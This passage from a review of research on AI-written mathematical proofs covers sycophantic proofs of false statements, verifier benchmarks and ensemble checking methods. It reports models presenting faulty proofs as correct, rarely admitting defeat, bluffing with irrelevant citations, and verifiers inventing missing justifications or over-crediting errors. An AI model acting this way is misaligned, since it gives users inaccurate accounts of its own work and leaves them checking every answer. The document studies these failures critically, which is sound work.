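Of the eleven models tested, GPT-5 tried to prove the false statements least often, in 28.5% of cases, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 33.1%. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so most often, at 70.1%. A majority vote across five GPT-5-mini calls determined how each response was classified, and it agreed with human labels on 95% of 240 responses.

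The researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning that the model accepts a user's false claim. To support the term, they also asked Qwen3-4B, a small model, to disprove the false statements, and it correctly disproved the great majority. This shows that the model could find the disproofs, but not that it had recognised the statements as false when asked to prove them, because a request for a disproof implies that the statement is false. When asked for a proof, the model may have started looking for one without considering that the statement might be false.

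Models are also more likely to try to prove a false statement when they could not solve the original problem. On the proof problems, GPT-5 tried to prove 20.8% of the false statements whose original versions it could solve, and 47.2% of those whose original versions it could not. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 32.2% and 54.8%. The models seem to invent proofs partly because they cannot find valid ones. The false versions of harder problems may also be harder to recognise, in which case the difference would have less to do with a willingness to agree.

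These results concern false statements, while most of the faulty proofs in the other studies are of true ones, so the connection is indirect. It is still plausible, because a model that produces a proof whenever someone asks for one will also do so when the statement is true but the model has not found a valid argument. Different prompts and further training on examples of the desired behaviour both reduced the number of invented proofs, but neither eliminated them.

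### Rarely admitting defeat

Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, and their most common failure is to find no solution. The models that Petrov and colleagues tested on the 2025 USAMO almost always presented their attempts as correct solutions. The notable exceptions were two attempts at the second problem in which o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous solution.

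In the Open Proof Corpus, only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model had been unable to solve the problem. o3 wrote 109 of those, and the other five models together wrote five. The prompt had asked for such admissions, so missing instructions do not explain why they were rare.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro was stuck, it sometimes cited the eighth geometry problem on the 2004 IMO shortlist. It did this in more than 15 solutions, often for problems that had nothing to do with geometry. No other model in the corpus did this. One of the unrelated problems concerns contestants who pay one euro for each move forward in a queue. The model derived a true but trivial equation, remarked that it "does not help by itself", and then appealed to the solution notes for the 2004 problem as if citing them could replace the missing step.

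Final-answer rewards would again explain part of this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or a blank earns 0. A guess with any chance p of being right then has a higher expected reward than an admission of failure. If a wrong answer costs c points instead, the expected reward for guessing is

p − (1 − p)c,

which is positive only if p > c/(1 + c). With c = 1, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above one half. This calculation shows what the incentive is, but not that the models learned their behaviour from it. If o3 had the same kind of incentive as the others, something else must explain why it admitted failure so much more often.

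Even o3 was more likely to produce a faulty proof than to report that it could not solve the problem. This matters more to users than the overall error rate. If a model solves 60% of problems and reports its failures, users know which 40% still need work, but they have to check every solution if the model presents them all as correct.

### Training on graded proofs

If rewards for final answers are part of the cause, rewards for whole proofs should help. DeepSeekMath-V2, a 685-billion-parameter model from late 2025, is one of the systems trained specifically to write proofs. *QED-Nano* describes DeepSeekMath-V2's training as a complex procedure that uses "meta-verifiers" and needs human judgments at several stages. Its developers did not release the training data or the reward functions, so others cannot easily find out which part of the procedure helped.

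QED-Nano is a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, and its developers published the whole procedure. They collected about 5,000 olympiad problems and had Gemini 3 Pro write a 7-point marking scheme for each. For one problem, about a sequence that eventually repeats, the scheme gives 1 point for a useful inequality, 4 for proving that the sequence is bounded and 2 for deducing that it repeats. Each scheme also lists typical mistakes that earn nothing and places where the grader should deduct points.

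During training, the model wrote 16 solutions per problem, and GPT-OSS-20B marked them according to the scheme. The developers left out problems that the original model solved easily or never solved. The model learns from how each solution's mark compares with the average, so it learns nothing from a problem when every solution gets the same mark.

During this training, scores rose on two sets of proof problems that the developers had kept out of the training data. The developers used GRPO, which Petrov and colleagues had suggested might be insufficient for tasks that need logical precision. The improvement suggests that the problem was less the method than what it rewarded. However, the developers did not run a comparison that rewarded final answers on the same problems, so some of the gain may have come from more practice on olympiad problems.

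The finished model had two other advantages. Before the reinforcement learning, the developers trained it to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. They kept incorrect proofs because they thought that even these could teach the model something about how to write a proof. The model also learned to work in rounds, summarising its progress after each one and continuing from the summary. This let it use far more computation on a problem than a single long solution would allow.

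With one attempt per problem, QED-Nano scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench and 45% on ProofBench, two collections of proof problems. A procedure that let it use up to 2 million tokens per problem raised these scores to 57% and 63%. Its 57% on IMO-ProofBench is close to the score of Gemini 3 Pro, a far larger model. QED-Nano also gave the uniqueness proof for the equation f(2x) + 2f(y) = f(f(x + y)), which the original Qwen model had left out.

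QED-Nano still made some errors of this kind after training on graded proofs, both in its calculation for triangles with a 60° angle and in its solution to the third problem of the 2025 IMO, which lacked a bound. The reward also depends on the grader, itself a model, detecting such errors. If the grader accepts a toy case or an unproved claim, training encourages the error, just as a reward for the final answer would.

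## How invalid steps pass step-level checking

Checking every step looks like a good defence against these errors, because a lucky answer is no longer enough. But consider this solution to the problem of maximising xyz for positive x, y and z with sum 6:

> 1. Try (2, 2, 2). The product is 8.
> 2. Try (1, 2, 3). The product is 6.
> 3. Try (1, 1, 4). The product is 4.
> 4. Both 6 and 4 are lower than 8.
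> 5. So the maximum is 8.

All five lines are true, so a checker that tests each line only for truth will pass the whole solution.

A checker can catch the invalid step in line 5 by asking whether the line follows from lines 1 to 4. It does not, because those four lines would still be true if some untried triple had a larger product.

### What a checker has to ask

Even this question cannot reveal that half of the proof is missing. If the writer changes line 5 to "So 8 is the largest of these three products", every line is true and follows from the lines before it, but the solution still has no bound. A checker that finds every step correct can conclude that the task is proved only after comparing what the solution proves with what the problem asked for.

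People who label steps by hand have the same difficulty. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts judge every step of model-written olympiad solutions. They instructed the experts to mark the last step as incorrect if a proof leaves out a whole case, since there is then "no concrete step to mark". Under this rule, the altered line 5 is incorrect, although there is nothing wrong with it as a statement about three products. A checker that judges the line in isolation will disagree with the expert.

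The experts and models also received different instructions. Experts had to check that every conclusion was *deducible* from earlier correct steps, while models had to check that a step was correct and logically *consistent* with earlier steps. "The maximum is 8" is consistent with the first four lines but not deducible from them, and "The maximum is 10" is consistent with them too. A model that follows its prompt literally could therefore accept line 5. This can explain only part of the disagreement between models and experts, since some models did very well with the same prompt.

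### Process reward models

The meaning of a process reward model's score for a step depends on the labels the model learned from, so a high score does not necessarily mean that the step is correct.

Some labels come from people who judged each step. A common and cheaper method needs only the final answer. To label a step, a language model continues the solution from that point N times, and a program counts how many continuations, m, end in the right answer. The label is m/N, which estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from there. (Some versions use 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise.)

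With eight continuations, the labels for the xyz problem might look like this:

| Solution so far | Continuations that answer 8 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Put z = 6 − x − y and maximise xy(6 − x − y)." | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |
| "By AM-GM, ∛(xyz) ≤ 2. Squaring gives xyz ≤ 4." | 1 of 8 | 0.125 |
| "Try (2, 2, 2). The product is 8." | 7 of 8 | 0.875 |
| All five lines of the bad solution | 8 of 8 | 1 |

The first three counts are invented, but the last one is not. The step "So the maximum is 8" states the right answer and leaves nothing else to work out, so its label is 1 however the writer reached that answer. In this example, trying (2, 2, 2) also gets a higher label than a valid substitution that requires some algebra afterwards.

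The label measures reasonably well whether a position is promising, which is useful to a program that searches for answers. But as Pandit and colleagues point out, it shows only whether a step could lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is correct. Problems that begin "prove that" have no final answer to check, so most of the training data comes from problems that do have one.

The alternative is a verifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Its instructions can state the criterion, for example that each step must follow from earlier ones, and it can use more computation on difficult steps. Others can also check its reasoning, though that reasoning may contain the same mistake as the proof.

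### Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues built a benchmark from 80 recent olympiad and Putnam problems to compare the two kinds of verifier on difficult proofs. It contains 200 solutions written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, divided into 1,860 steps. Fifty-two annotators spent more than 500 hours on it in total, and every solution went through three more rounds of review after the first.

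The experts judged 1,080 steps correct and 780 incorrect. The published rates imply that only 42 of the solutions had no incorrect step. A step counts as incorrect if it relies on an earlier incorrect one, so a single mistake can account for several of the 780.

The main score combines two rates. Let a be the share of correct steps that the verifier accepts, and c the share of incorrect steps that it catches. The balanced F1 score is

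2ac/(a + c).

A verifier that accepts every step has a = 1 and c = 0, so it scores 0, even though it would be correct on about 58% of these steps. A verifier that decides each step by coin toss scores about 50%.

The best-known result is for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model from Alibaba. It scored 78.3 at finding the first wrong step on ProcessBench, an older benchmark, but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Its rates on Hard2Verify match accepting 10 of 18 correct solutions and locating the first error in 23 of 82 faulty ones. Pandit and colleagues used 100 other solutions to choose the score below which a step counts as wrong.

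The benchmarks differ in several ways, so this fall may not be due to training labels that come from final answers. ProcessBench has easier problems on average, weaker models wrote its solutions, and only about 10% of its problems are open-ended, compared with 78.5% in Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B, a general chat model, fell even further on the same task, from 58.0 to 2.5. For both kinds of verifier, a high score on ProcessBench does not carry over to harder proofs.

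The results below are from the task of judging every step. PRM stands for process reward model, and the other verifiers write out their reasoning.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted (%) | Incorrect steps caught (%) | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 78.6 | 83.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5 | 61.7 | 74.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 60.4 |
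| UniversalPRM-7B (PRM) | 80.0 | 48.4 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (PRM) | 89.5 | 22.1 | 35.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B (PRM) | 51.6 | 25.5 | 34.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4 | 10.1 | 18.4 |

Verifiers that write out their reasoning can still miss most incorrect steps. The weak ones accept correct steps about as often as the strong ones do, but they score badly because they mark nearly every step correct. Llama-3.3-70B agreed with the experts on about 61% of the steps but missed nine out of ten incorrect ones.

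Skywork-PRM-7B failed differently. It accepted 51.6% of the correct steps and 74.5% of the incorrect ones, so its acceptance of a step was weak evidence that the step was incorrect.

Even GPT-5 often rejected a solution without finding the right fault. When it judged each step, it found at least one incorrect step in 93.7% of the faulty solutions, but when asked for the first incorrect step, it named the right one in only 62.7% of them. Selecting the first step that GPT-5 had marked wrong in its step-by-step verdicts worked better than asking it for that step directly (a balanced F1 of 75.7 instead of 69.7), perhaps because judging each step made it consider every one.

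Pandit and colleagues also read some of the verdicts of Seed-OSS-36B, a ByteDance model, and found that it tended to accept claims with too little support. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two polynomials agree at a single point and then treated them as identical, with equal coefficients. (By that argument, x² and x would be the same polynomial, since they agree at x = 1.) Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the generalisation. In another solution, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a problem about a real number into cases by its integer and fractional parts, but covered only one. Seed-OSS-36B accepted that step too, while the experts noted the missing case. In both solutions, the calculations that a verifier can repeat are correct, but part of the argument is missing.

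### Newer results on the same steps

Newer models have barely changed the best scores. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, ran the original prompt with GPT-5.4 and got a balanced F1 of 85.3, compared with 85.8 for GPT-5. With their own prompt, which has the model describe each defect and rate its severity, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9. These differences are within the margin of error of about 3 points. The remaining errors may be hard to find, or some human labels may be wrong.

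Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 with the longer prompt. About 82% of the steps it flagged were in fact incorrect, but it caught only 62.5% of the incorrect steps. Missing incorrect steps was also the main weakness of the weak verifiers of 2025, which missed far more of them.

One correct catch in the study shows what checking a step can involve. A solution concerned the equation

rᵏ + rᵏ⁻¹ + … + r − k = 0

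and claimed that every root other than r = 1 has absolute value below 1. A verifier tried k = 2, where the left side is (r − 1)(r + 2), and found the root −2. The claim is in fact exactly backwards. If |r| ≤ 1, the k powers of r can add up to k only if each of them equals 1, so every root other than 1 has absolute value *above* 1. The solution had ruled out only the other numbers with absolute value exactly 1. A reader who follows its argument line by line will find a correct use of the triangle inequality, followed by a conclusion about numbers that the argument never mentioned.

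Wang and colleagues also had three runs of gpt-oss-120b discuss their findings before agreeing on a verdict. The best single run scored 69.3 and the three together scored 82.3, mostly because they caught more of the incorrect steps. A majority vote did worse than discussion because the runs seldom flagged the same step. Most of the gain could be achieved by counting a step as wrong if any run flagged it. Many misses are therefore partly due to chance, and the same model may catch an error on its next attempt.

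An invalid step can also pass when it uses a stronger version of an earlier result than the solution proved. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* includes a solution that first shows that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all non-zero elements of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. A verifier may lose track of exactly what was proved about signs if several pages separate the two statements, and a verifier given only the lemma cannot check it against the earlier result.

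The system in that paper first rewrites a proof as blocks, each with its premises written out, which gives the verifier both statements. In tests with GPT-5.4 mini on Hard2Verify, this method and direct judging had each caught about 90% of the incorrect steps after eight runs, but the method with rewriting had wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. Grading the original steps one at a time did worse than the full method, whether or not the verifier had access to the rest of the solution.

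### Repeating the error or repairing it

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what a verifier writes when it accepts a faulty proof. It compares two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller open models on three sets of human-graded olympiad proofs. The verifier sees only the problem and the proof, and answers "correct" or "incorrect". Two of the sets are marked from 0 to 7, and only a 7 counts as correct in the main tests on them.

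The smaller models trailed the frontier models by no more than about 10 percentage points in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of faulty proofs rejected. Almost all of the difference came from missed errors, which were on average 13.3 points more common in the smaller models, while false alarms differed by only 1.1 points. The smaller models also changed their verdict more often when they judged the same proof three times.

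Naik and colleagues illustrate two ways GPT-OSS-120B misses an error. In one, a proof combines inequalities in a way that proves nothing, and the verifier repeats the flawed argument and approves it. In the other, a proof does not cover all the cases, and the verifier makes up the missing justification, then accepts the proof as if the writer had included that justification. They found both failures in all the models whose missed errors they examined.

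The first failure could occur with DeepSeek-R1's invalid proof that a certain sum is at least 2. A verifier might write, "The sum is at least 3 − S/3. Since S ≥ 3, this gives 3 − 1 = 2, as claimed." This repeats the proof's calculation without checking the direction of the second inequality, which the minus sign reverses.

For the second failure, suppose a verifier reads the five lines about xyz and writes, "The answer 8 is right, since by AM-GM the product is at most (6/3)³ = 8. The solution is correct." The verifier has supplied a proof of the bound that the solution lacks. A strong mathematician is probably more likely to do this than a weak one, because the missing argument comes to mind easily. Most errors on Hard2Verify are different, in that verifiers that are better at solving problems tend to catch more of them.

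### Twelve prompts and an ensemble

Naik and colleagues then tested whether GPT-OSS-120B could find the errors with better instructions. They chose 140 faulty and 60 correct proofs, and had GPT-5 Mini describe the error in each faulty one with the help of a correct proof and a marking scheme. A coding agent, Claude Code, revised a set of prompts until at least one of them led GPT-OSS-120B to the described error in nearly every faulty proof. The search produced twelve:

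| Prompt | What the verifier has to do |
|---|---|
| Standard | decide whether the solution is sound and its answer right |
| Strict Grader | quote a few sentences at a time, check them and fill no gaps |
| Unverified Claim Hunter | find claims without a proof or a well-known source |
| Informal Argument Detector | find appeals to intuition and approximate values treated as exact |
| First Error Finder | stop at the first step that fails |
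| Competition Coordinator | mark as an IMO official would |
| Non-Sequitur Detector | check every "therefore", "hence" and "so" |
| Logic Chain Verifier | list the premises of each claim and check that it follows |
| Extreme Skeptic | assume that the proof is wrong until fully convinced |
| Proof Repair | look for changes that the proof needs, and reject it if there are any |
| Justification Gap Finder | find steps that would need more support in a competition |
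| False Lemma Verifier | try to refute each stated lemma with a small example |

The Logic Chain Verifier prompt caught the wrongly combined inequalities, and the Proof Repair prompt caught the missing cases. The verifier tends to repair proofs as it checks them, and the Proof Repair prompt uses each repair as evidence that something was missing. On the five lines about xyz, the Non-Sequitur Detector prompt directs the verifier to "So the maximum is 8". The False Lemma Verifier prompt would probably find nothing there, because none of the lines is false.

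Together, the prompts found all but 3 of the 140 errors (all but 5, according to the paper's introduction). Even Extreme Skeptic alone found only 108. Strict Grader and False Lemma Verifier gave different results on 51% of the problems. With the same prompts, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B found 137 errors and Qwen3.5-35B found 90.

This is good evidence that the model can recognise most of these errors when prompted to look for the right thing. It is weaker evidence about new proofs, since the search used the same 140 proofs to choose the prompts. The error descriptions came from a model, and the researchers inspected only 15 of them. GPT-OSS-120B also judged whether its own findings matched the descriptions.

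A verifier can catch most errors by rejecting nearly every proof. With some of the twelve prompts, verifiers rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs, and a system that rejected a proof whenever any prompt led to a rejection would raise at least as many false alarms as the strictest prompt alone. One of the three general prompts in the main comparison, which required strict step-by-step checking, brought missed errors close to zero for most models, but it led them to reject so many correct proofs that GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues suggest that a verifier checking step by step may overlook parts of the proof's overall structure that resolve an apparent problem.

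A second search therefore looked for prompts that also accept correct proofs. The resulting ensemble runs a general grading prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each. It accepts a proof if at least eight of these twelve calls accept it.

One of the specialised prompts, Entailment Analysis, contains the check that the five-line solution needs. The verifier must state what the problem requires and what the proof actually proves, then look for gaps between the two. The prompt's list of possible gaps includes a proof that "works for special cases but claims generality". But this prompt accounts for only one of the twelve votes, and the ensemble rejects a proof only if at least five calls reject it, so an error that only this prompt reveals still gets through.

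The ensemble improved all the open models. Naik and colleagues report maximum gains of 9.1 points in balanced accuracy and 15.9 points in consistency. They also report that Qwen3.5-35B rose from 75.5% to 85.2% on one set of proofs, which would be a gain of 9.7 points. On that set it did better than the frontier models, which did not use the ensemble. Repeating the best single prompt twelve times helped less, and putting all the instructions into one long prompt hardly helped. The benefit seems to come from checking for different things in separate attempts, as the IneqMath judges do.

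On the largest set, GPT-OSS-120B with the ensemble still missed 14% of the faulty proofs and rejected 14% of the correct ones. Some of the proofs in this set were also used in the search for prompts. GPT-5.2 missed 5% of the faulty proofs without any ensemble. The paper's conclusion that frontier models are not essential for checking proofs holds for average accuracy. But the difference between 5% and 14% is large for someone whose main concern is that no faulty proof gets through.

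### Too many points for a faulty proof

A verifier can notice an error and still give the proof too much credit. Ospanov and colleagues also had models mark their 48 USAMO solutions with planted errors. They measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa,

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ)/(Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²/49.

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of solutions that got mark i from one grader and j from the other, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if the two sets of marks were unrelated. A disagreement of one point has weight 1/49, and a disagreement of seven points has weight 1. Perfect agreement gives κ = 1, and agreement no better than chance gives κ = 0.

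The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, every model's agreement with the human marks was below 0.70, and without them the best model reached only 0.53. The sample covers just six problems, so small differences between models mean little, but the drop without the extra material is considerable. A few smaller models, such as GPT-5-mini, did better without it because they often failed to follow the reference solution.

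A reference solution seems to help less when the verdict is only "correct" or "incorrect". Dekoninck and colleagues gave judges the correct solutions to problems in the Open Proof Corpus, and no judge's accuracy changed significantly (GPT-5's went from 89.3% to 89.0%). The difference may be due to the marking scheme, which specifies how many points each part is worth. Knowing one correct proof is less useful for deciding whether a step in another proof follows.

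In one case that Ospanov and colleagues describe, a proof by induction shifts an index by one, so the induction hypothesis no longer applies to the expression in the proof. The model identified the shift but called it "a minor typographical error" and gave full marks. The human mark was 5. Much as GPT-OSS-120B did when it filled in missing cases, the model graded the proof that the writer presumably meant to write.

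Marking schemes can also lead a grader to credit steps that depend on an earlier error. The scheme for the first problem of the 2025 USAMO gives 1 point for a formula for each digit, 3 for transforming it, 2 for bounding the result and 1 for choosing N. If a solution gets the transformation wrong, the expression it then bounds is no longer the digit, so the bound does not help to prove the claim. A grader that marks each item without checking what it depends on could still award the other 4 points. Ospanov and colleagues note that a solution with a gap in a fundamental step typically loses points under several headings.

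They conclude that the main fault of model graders on these solutions is giving too many points, not inconsistency. This was true of three of the four models they examined most closely. After a vote among 16 attempts, Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.4 points too many on average, Qwen3.5-27B gave 1.8 too many, and Kimi K2.5 gave 2.2 too many. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which agreed best with the experts, gave 0.6 points too few.

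In the induction case, nearly all the attempts gave the same wrong mark, so voting could not correct it. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' results, in which extra runs of the same model caught many errors that one run had missed. The difference is probably due in part to temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary between runs. Ospanov and colleagues set it to 0.1, which makes repeated answers very similar, while Wang and colleagues used 1.0. The tasks also differ. More runs can help when a verifier misses an error, but they are less likely to help when it detects the error but consistently accepts it.

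### Models judging their own proofs

Using the same model to write and check a proof is convenient, but the model may make the same mistake twice. Dekoninck and colleagues compared how accurately four models judged proofs by each other and by themselves:

| Judge | Accuracy on its own proofs (%) | Accuracy on the other three models' proofs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4 | 80.6 to 91.6 |
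| o4-mini | 81.3 | 83.1 to 86.9 |
| o3 | 76.9 | 84.8 to 87.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.4 | 79.1 to 81.9 |

Three of the four models were least accurate when judging their own proofs, while Qwen3-235B was most accurate on its own. The researchers take the lower accuracy as a sign that models struggle to recognise their own mistakes. The evidence is clearest for o3. For o4-mini, the gap to the next lowest figure is less than 2 points, which could easily be chance in a test set of only 292 proofs. Accuracy also counts false alarms, so a judge with lower accuracy did not necessarily miss more errors.

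Hard2Verify measures mistakes on incorrect and correct steps separately, and its findings suggest another explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro's results. As a verifier, this model caught a smaller share of the incorrect steps in its own solutions than in other models' solutions. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions, not on its own, so the errors in them may be harder to see. Gemini 2.5 Pro did show some preference for its own work when judging correct steps, accepting 92.9% of those in its own solutions and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's.

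A model can still be useful as a checker of its own proofs. In Hard2Verify, all three models that wrote solutions usually judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly. But this doesn't guarantee that a model will catch most errors. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were entirely correct, and its errors were the easiest for all three verifiers to catch, yet as a verifier it missed more than half of the incorrect steps in the benchmark.

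## Methods that catch more of these errors

A verifier that checks the same proof several times may find an error it missed at first. Rejecting the proof if any check finds an error therefore catches more faulty proofs, but each extra check also raises the chance of rejecting a valid one.

### One rejection is enough

Pessimistic verification, as Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) call it in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, rejects a proof if any one of several checks reports an error. Suppose each check has a 30% chance of finding the error in a faulty proof, and the checks are independent. The chance that at least one of seven checks finds it is 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92%, while the chance that a majority do is only about 13%. But if each check has a 3% chance of wrongly rejecting a valid proof, the chance that at least one of the seven rejects it is 1 − 0.97⁷, or about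 19%. Checks by the same model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so in practice the 92% and the 19% would both be lower.

The simplest version repeats the same check on the whole proof. Another divides the proof into short pieces and directs one check to each piece. The version that worked best combines the two by checking the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stopping as soon as a check finds an error. Three rounds take at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks, and obvious errors take only one.

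The combined version, tested with GPT-5-mini on 1,000 olympiad-level proofs, raised the share of faulty proofs caught from about 66% to 82%, but false alarms also rose from 8% to 15%.

Some of these false alarms were not really false. Huang and colleagues read a sample of the proofs that human graders had marked correct and the verifier had rejected:

| Verifier | Rejections examined | Critical error missed by the graders | Minor slip | No real error |
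|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The researchers conclude that benchmarks underestimate strong verifiers. That seems right, although the people who designed the method also classified the cases, and 9 of GPT-5's 20 rejections were for slips that many graders would forgive. For the small Qwen model, nearly all the rejections counted as false alarms were indeed mistaken.

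In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, another group reports similar mistakes in Hard2Verify, the benchmark with expert labels for every step. After rechecking its solutions, the researchers changed five of the 42 "valid" ones to "invalid". One of the five leaves out the proof of an upper bound, which takes a full page in the official solution. Another concerns a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The solution claims that every cut must run all the way across, so that the pieces are parallel strips. A counterexample is a square cut in half horizontally, with only the lower half then cut vertically. The vertical cut ends in the middle of a side of the upper piece, so no three pieces share a corner there.

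Huang and colleagues also used their method to help a model solve problems. Gemini 3 Pro wrote solutions to the 2025 IMO and revised them until the verifier accepted them. It scored 13 out of 42 points without any checks, 17 with twelve repeated checks of the whole proof, and 22 with the combined version, which used about a quarter fewer tokens than the repeated checks. However, its score on the fifth problem fell from 6 to 4 with either kind of check. A single run on six problems is also not much evidence.

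### Proposing errors, then checking the proposals

OSVerify, the system that *One-Sided Verification* introduces, tries to keep the benefit of many checks without the false alarms. Its designers argue that it is easier to decide whether a particular objection is right than to search a whole proof for something wrong. The system works in four steps:

1. A model splits the solution in two at a suitable point, then splits each half again unless it is too short. Together with the whole solution, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces.
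2. For each piece, the model lists possible errors and explains how each would invalidate the solution. It always has the full problem and solution in front of it.
3. In separate calls, the model labels each proposed error as not real, minor or substantial. It does this 16 times per error.
4. The system rejects the solution if enough of the 16 votes for any one error are "substantial".

The solution that tries three triples and concludes that the maximum of xyz is 8 has no wrong calculation, but it does not prove that xyz can never exceed 8. For such cases, the instructions for the second step include the label "TASK_INCOMPLETE". It applies, for example, when a solution gives a construction or a bound but "does not prove optimality", or when a "find all" solution only checks examples. The model may use this label only when it looks at the whole solution, because a single piece lacks the rest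 of the argument.

The third step filters out bad objections. Suppose the model's objection to the valid AM-GM proof is that −2, −2 and 10 add up to 6 and have product 40. Under the instructions, a counterexample must satisfy all the conditions of the claim. These numbers are not all positive, so the correct label is "not real". An objection that the proof does not mention cubing both sides would be labeled "minor".

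The researchers compared OSVerify with voting, in which the model judges the whole solution 16 times and the system rejects it if enough judgments are negative. For each method, they set the threshold to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. They chose a relatively weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate problems that a verifier could not reliably solve itself.

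| Test set | Invalid solutions | Valid solutions | Rejected by voting (%) | Rejected by OSVerify (%) | With trained validator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam | 58 | 50 | 38.4 | 70.4 | 89.6 |
| Hard2Verify | 163 | 37 | 69.2 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| First Proof | 59 | 35 | 35.9 | 58.0 | 62.3 |

(The percentages are shares of the invalid solutions.)

More votes do not close the gap. Going from 16 to 64 votes on the Putnam set lowered the voting result from 41.4% to 39.7%. Rejecting a solution after a single negative vote out of 16 did even worse, because on the Putnam and First Proof sets it always produced too many false alarms to meet the 5% limit. This rule is the simplest form of pessimistic verification, and the comparison did not include the form that checks halves and quarters.

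The last column shows the effect of training the model on only the third step, using 1,687 proposed errors labelled as substantial or not. Training made the largest difference when the researchers allowed no false alarms, raising the share of invalid Putnam solutions rejected from 0% to 85.8%. That limit is very strict, because a single valid solution with 16 wrong votes for the same objection leaves no usable threshold.

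The results in the table are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same solutions they tested. For the Putnam problems, they also ran a more realistic test, with a threshold based on 100 other valid solutions. OSVerify still did well, rejecting 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones, but with only 50 valid solutions, its actual false alarm rate could be over 10%. Voting rejected no solutions, valid or invalid, because the same procedure set a threshold that no solution could exceed.

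The designers then ran OSVerify with stronger models on eleven OpenAI preprints, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in its field. It found mistakes in all eleven, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions stood after revision, so checking the conclusions alone could not have revealed the mistakes. Because every paper contained a mistake, the review does not show how often OSVerify would wrongly report one in a correct paper.

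It accepted proofs of three open statements related to the Langlands programme, a large research effort connecting number theory with other fields, and experts later confirmed the proofs. It also found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for over 50 years. Human readers and twelve rounds of review by other AI systems had missed the mistake.

### What a better filter saves

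If experts read only the proofs that a verifier accepts, a better verifier saves them time. Let p be the share of candidate proofs that are valid, r the share of invalid proofs that the verifier rejects, and f the share of valid proofs that it rejects. *One-Sided Verification* gives the average number of proofs that experts must read for each valid one they find:

1 + (1 − p)(1 − r)/(p(1 − f)).

Suppose 10 of 100 candidate proofs are valid and a verifier never rejects a valid proof. If it rejects 40% of the 90 invalid proofs, experts have to read the other 54 and the 10 valid ones, for a total of 64, or 6.4 per valid proof. If it rejects 70%, they have to read 27 invalid proofs and the 10 valid ones, for a total of 37, or 3.7 per valid proof.

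The absolute reduction is larger when valid proofs are rarer. If only 1% of candidates are valid, the same improvement lowers the number from 60.4 to 30.7.

A verifier can score well on this formula even if it rejects many valid proofs. In the first example, one that rejects 95% of the invalid proofs and half of the valid ones needs only 1.9 reviews per valid proof, because the formula does not count the five valid proofs that reviewers never see. The researchers therefore first limit how many valid proofs the verifier rejects, and only then try to reject as many invalid ones as possible.

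### Rewriting a proof as separate blocks

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* takes a different approach. Its system rewrites the proof as blocks in ordinary language before checking it. For the solution with three triples, a block might look like this:

> Premises: x, y and z are positive, and x + y + z = 6.
> Conclusion: xyz ≤ 8.
> Proof: The triples (2, 2, 2), (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1, 4) have products 8, 6 and 4.

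The fault is much easier to see here than in "So the maximum is 8", because the block contains a claim about every triple but only three triples as evidence.

The verifier checks one block of the proof at a time. It accepts the conclusions of any other blocks that this block relies on, but it must confirm that the premises of those conclusions hold wherever the proof uses them. For example, if a block proves an inequality for positive numbers, the verifier should notice when a later block applies the inequality to a number that could be negative. Another model then decides which of the reported faults are serious enough to count.

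The format also forbids circular dependencies between blocks, which rules out one kind of circular argument. It would miss the circular use of l'Hôpital's rule to find the limit of (sin x)/x at 0, because the textbook proof of the derivative of sin x uses that limit, and none of the blocks contains that proof.

On competition problems, the method caught many more of the faulty proofs than direct judging did and raised fewer false objections to individual steps, but its rejections of whole proofs were not consistently more reliable.

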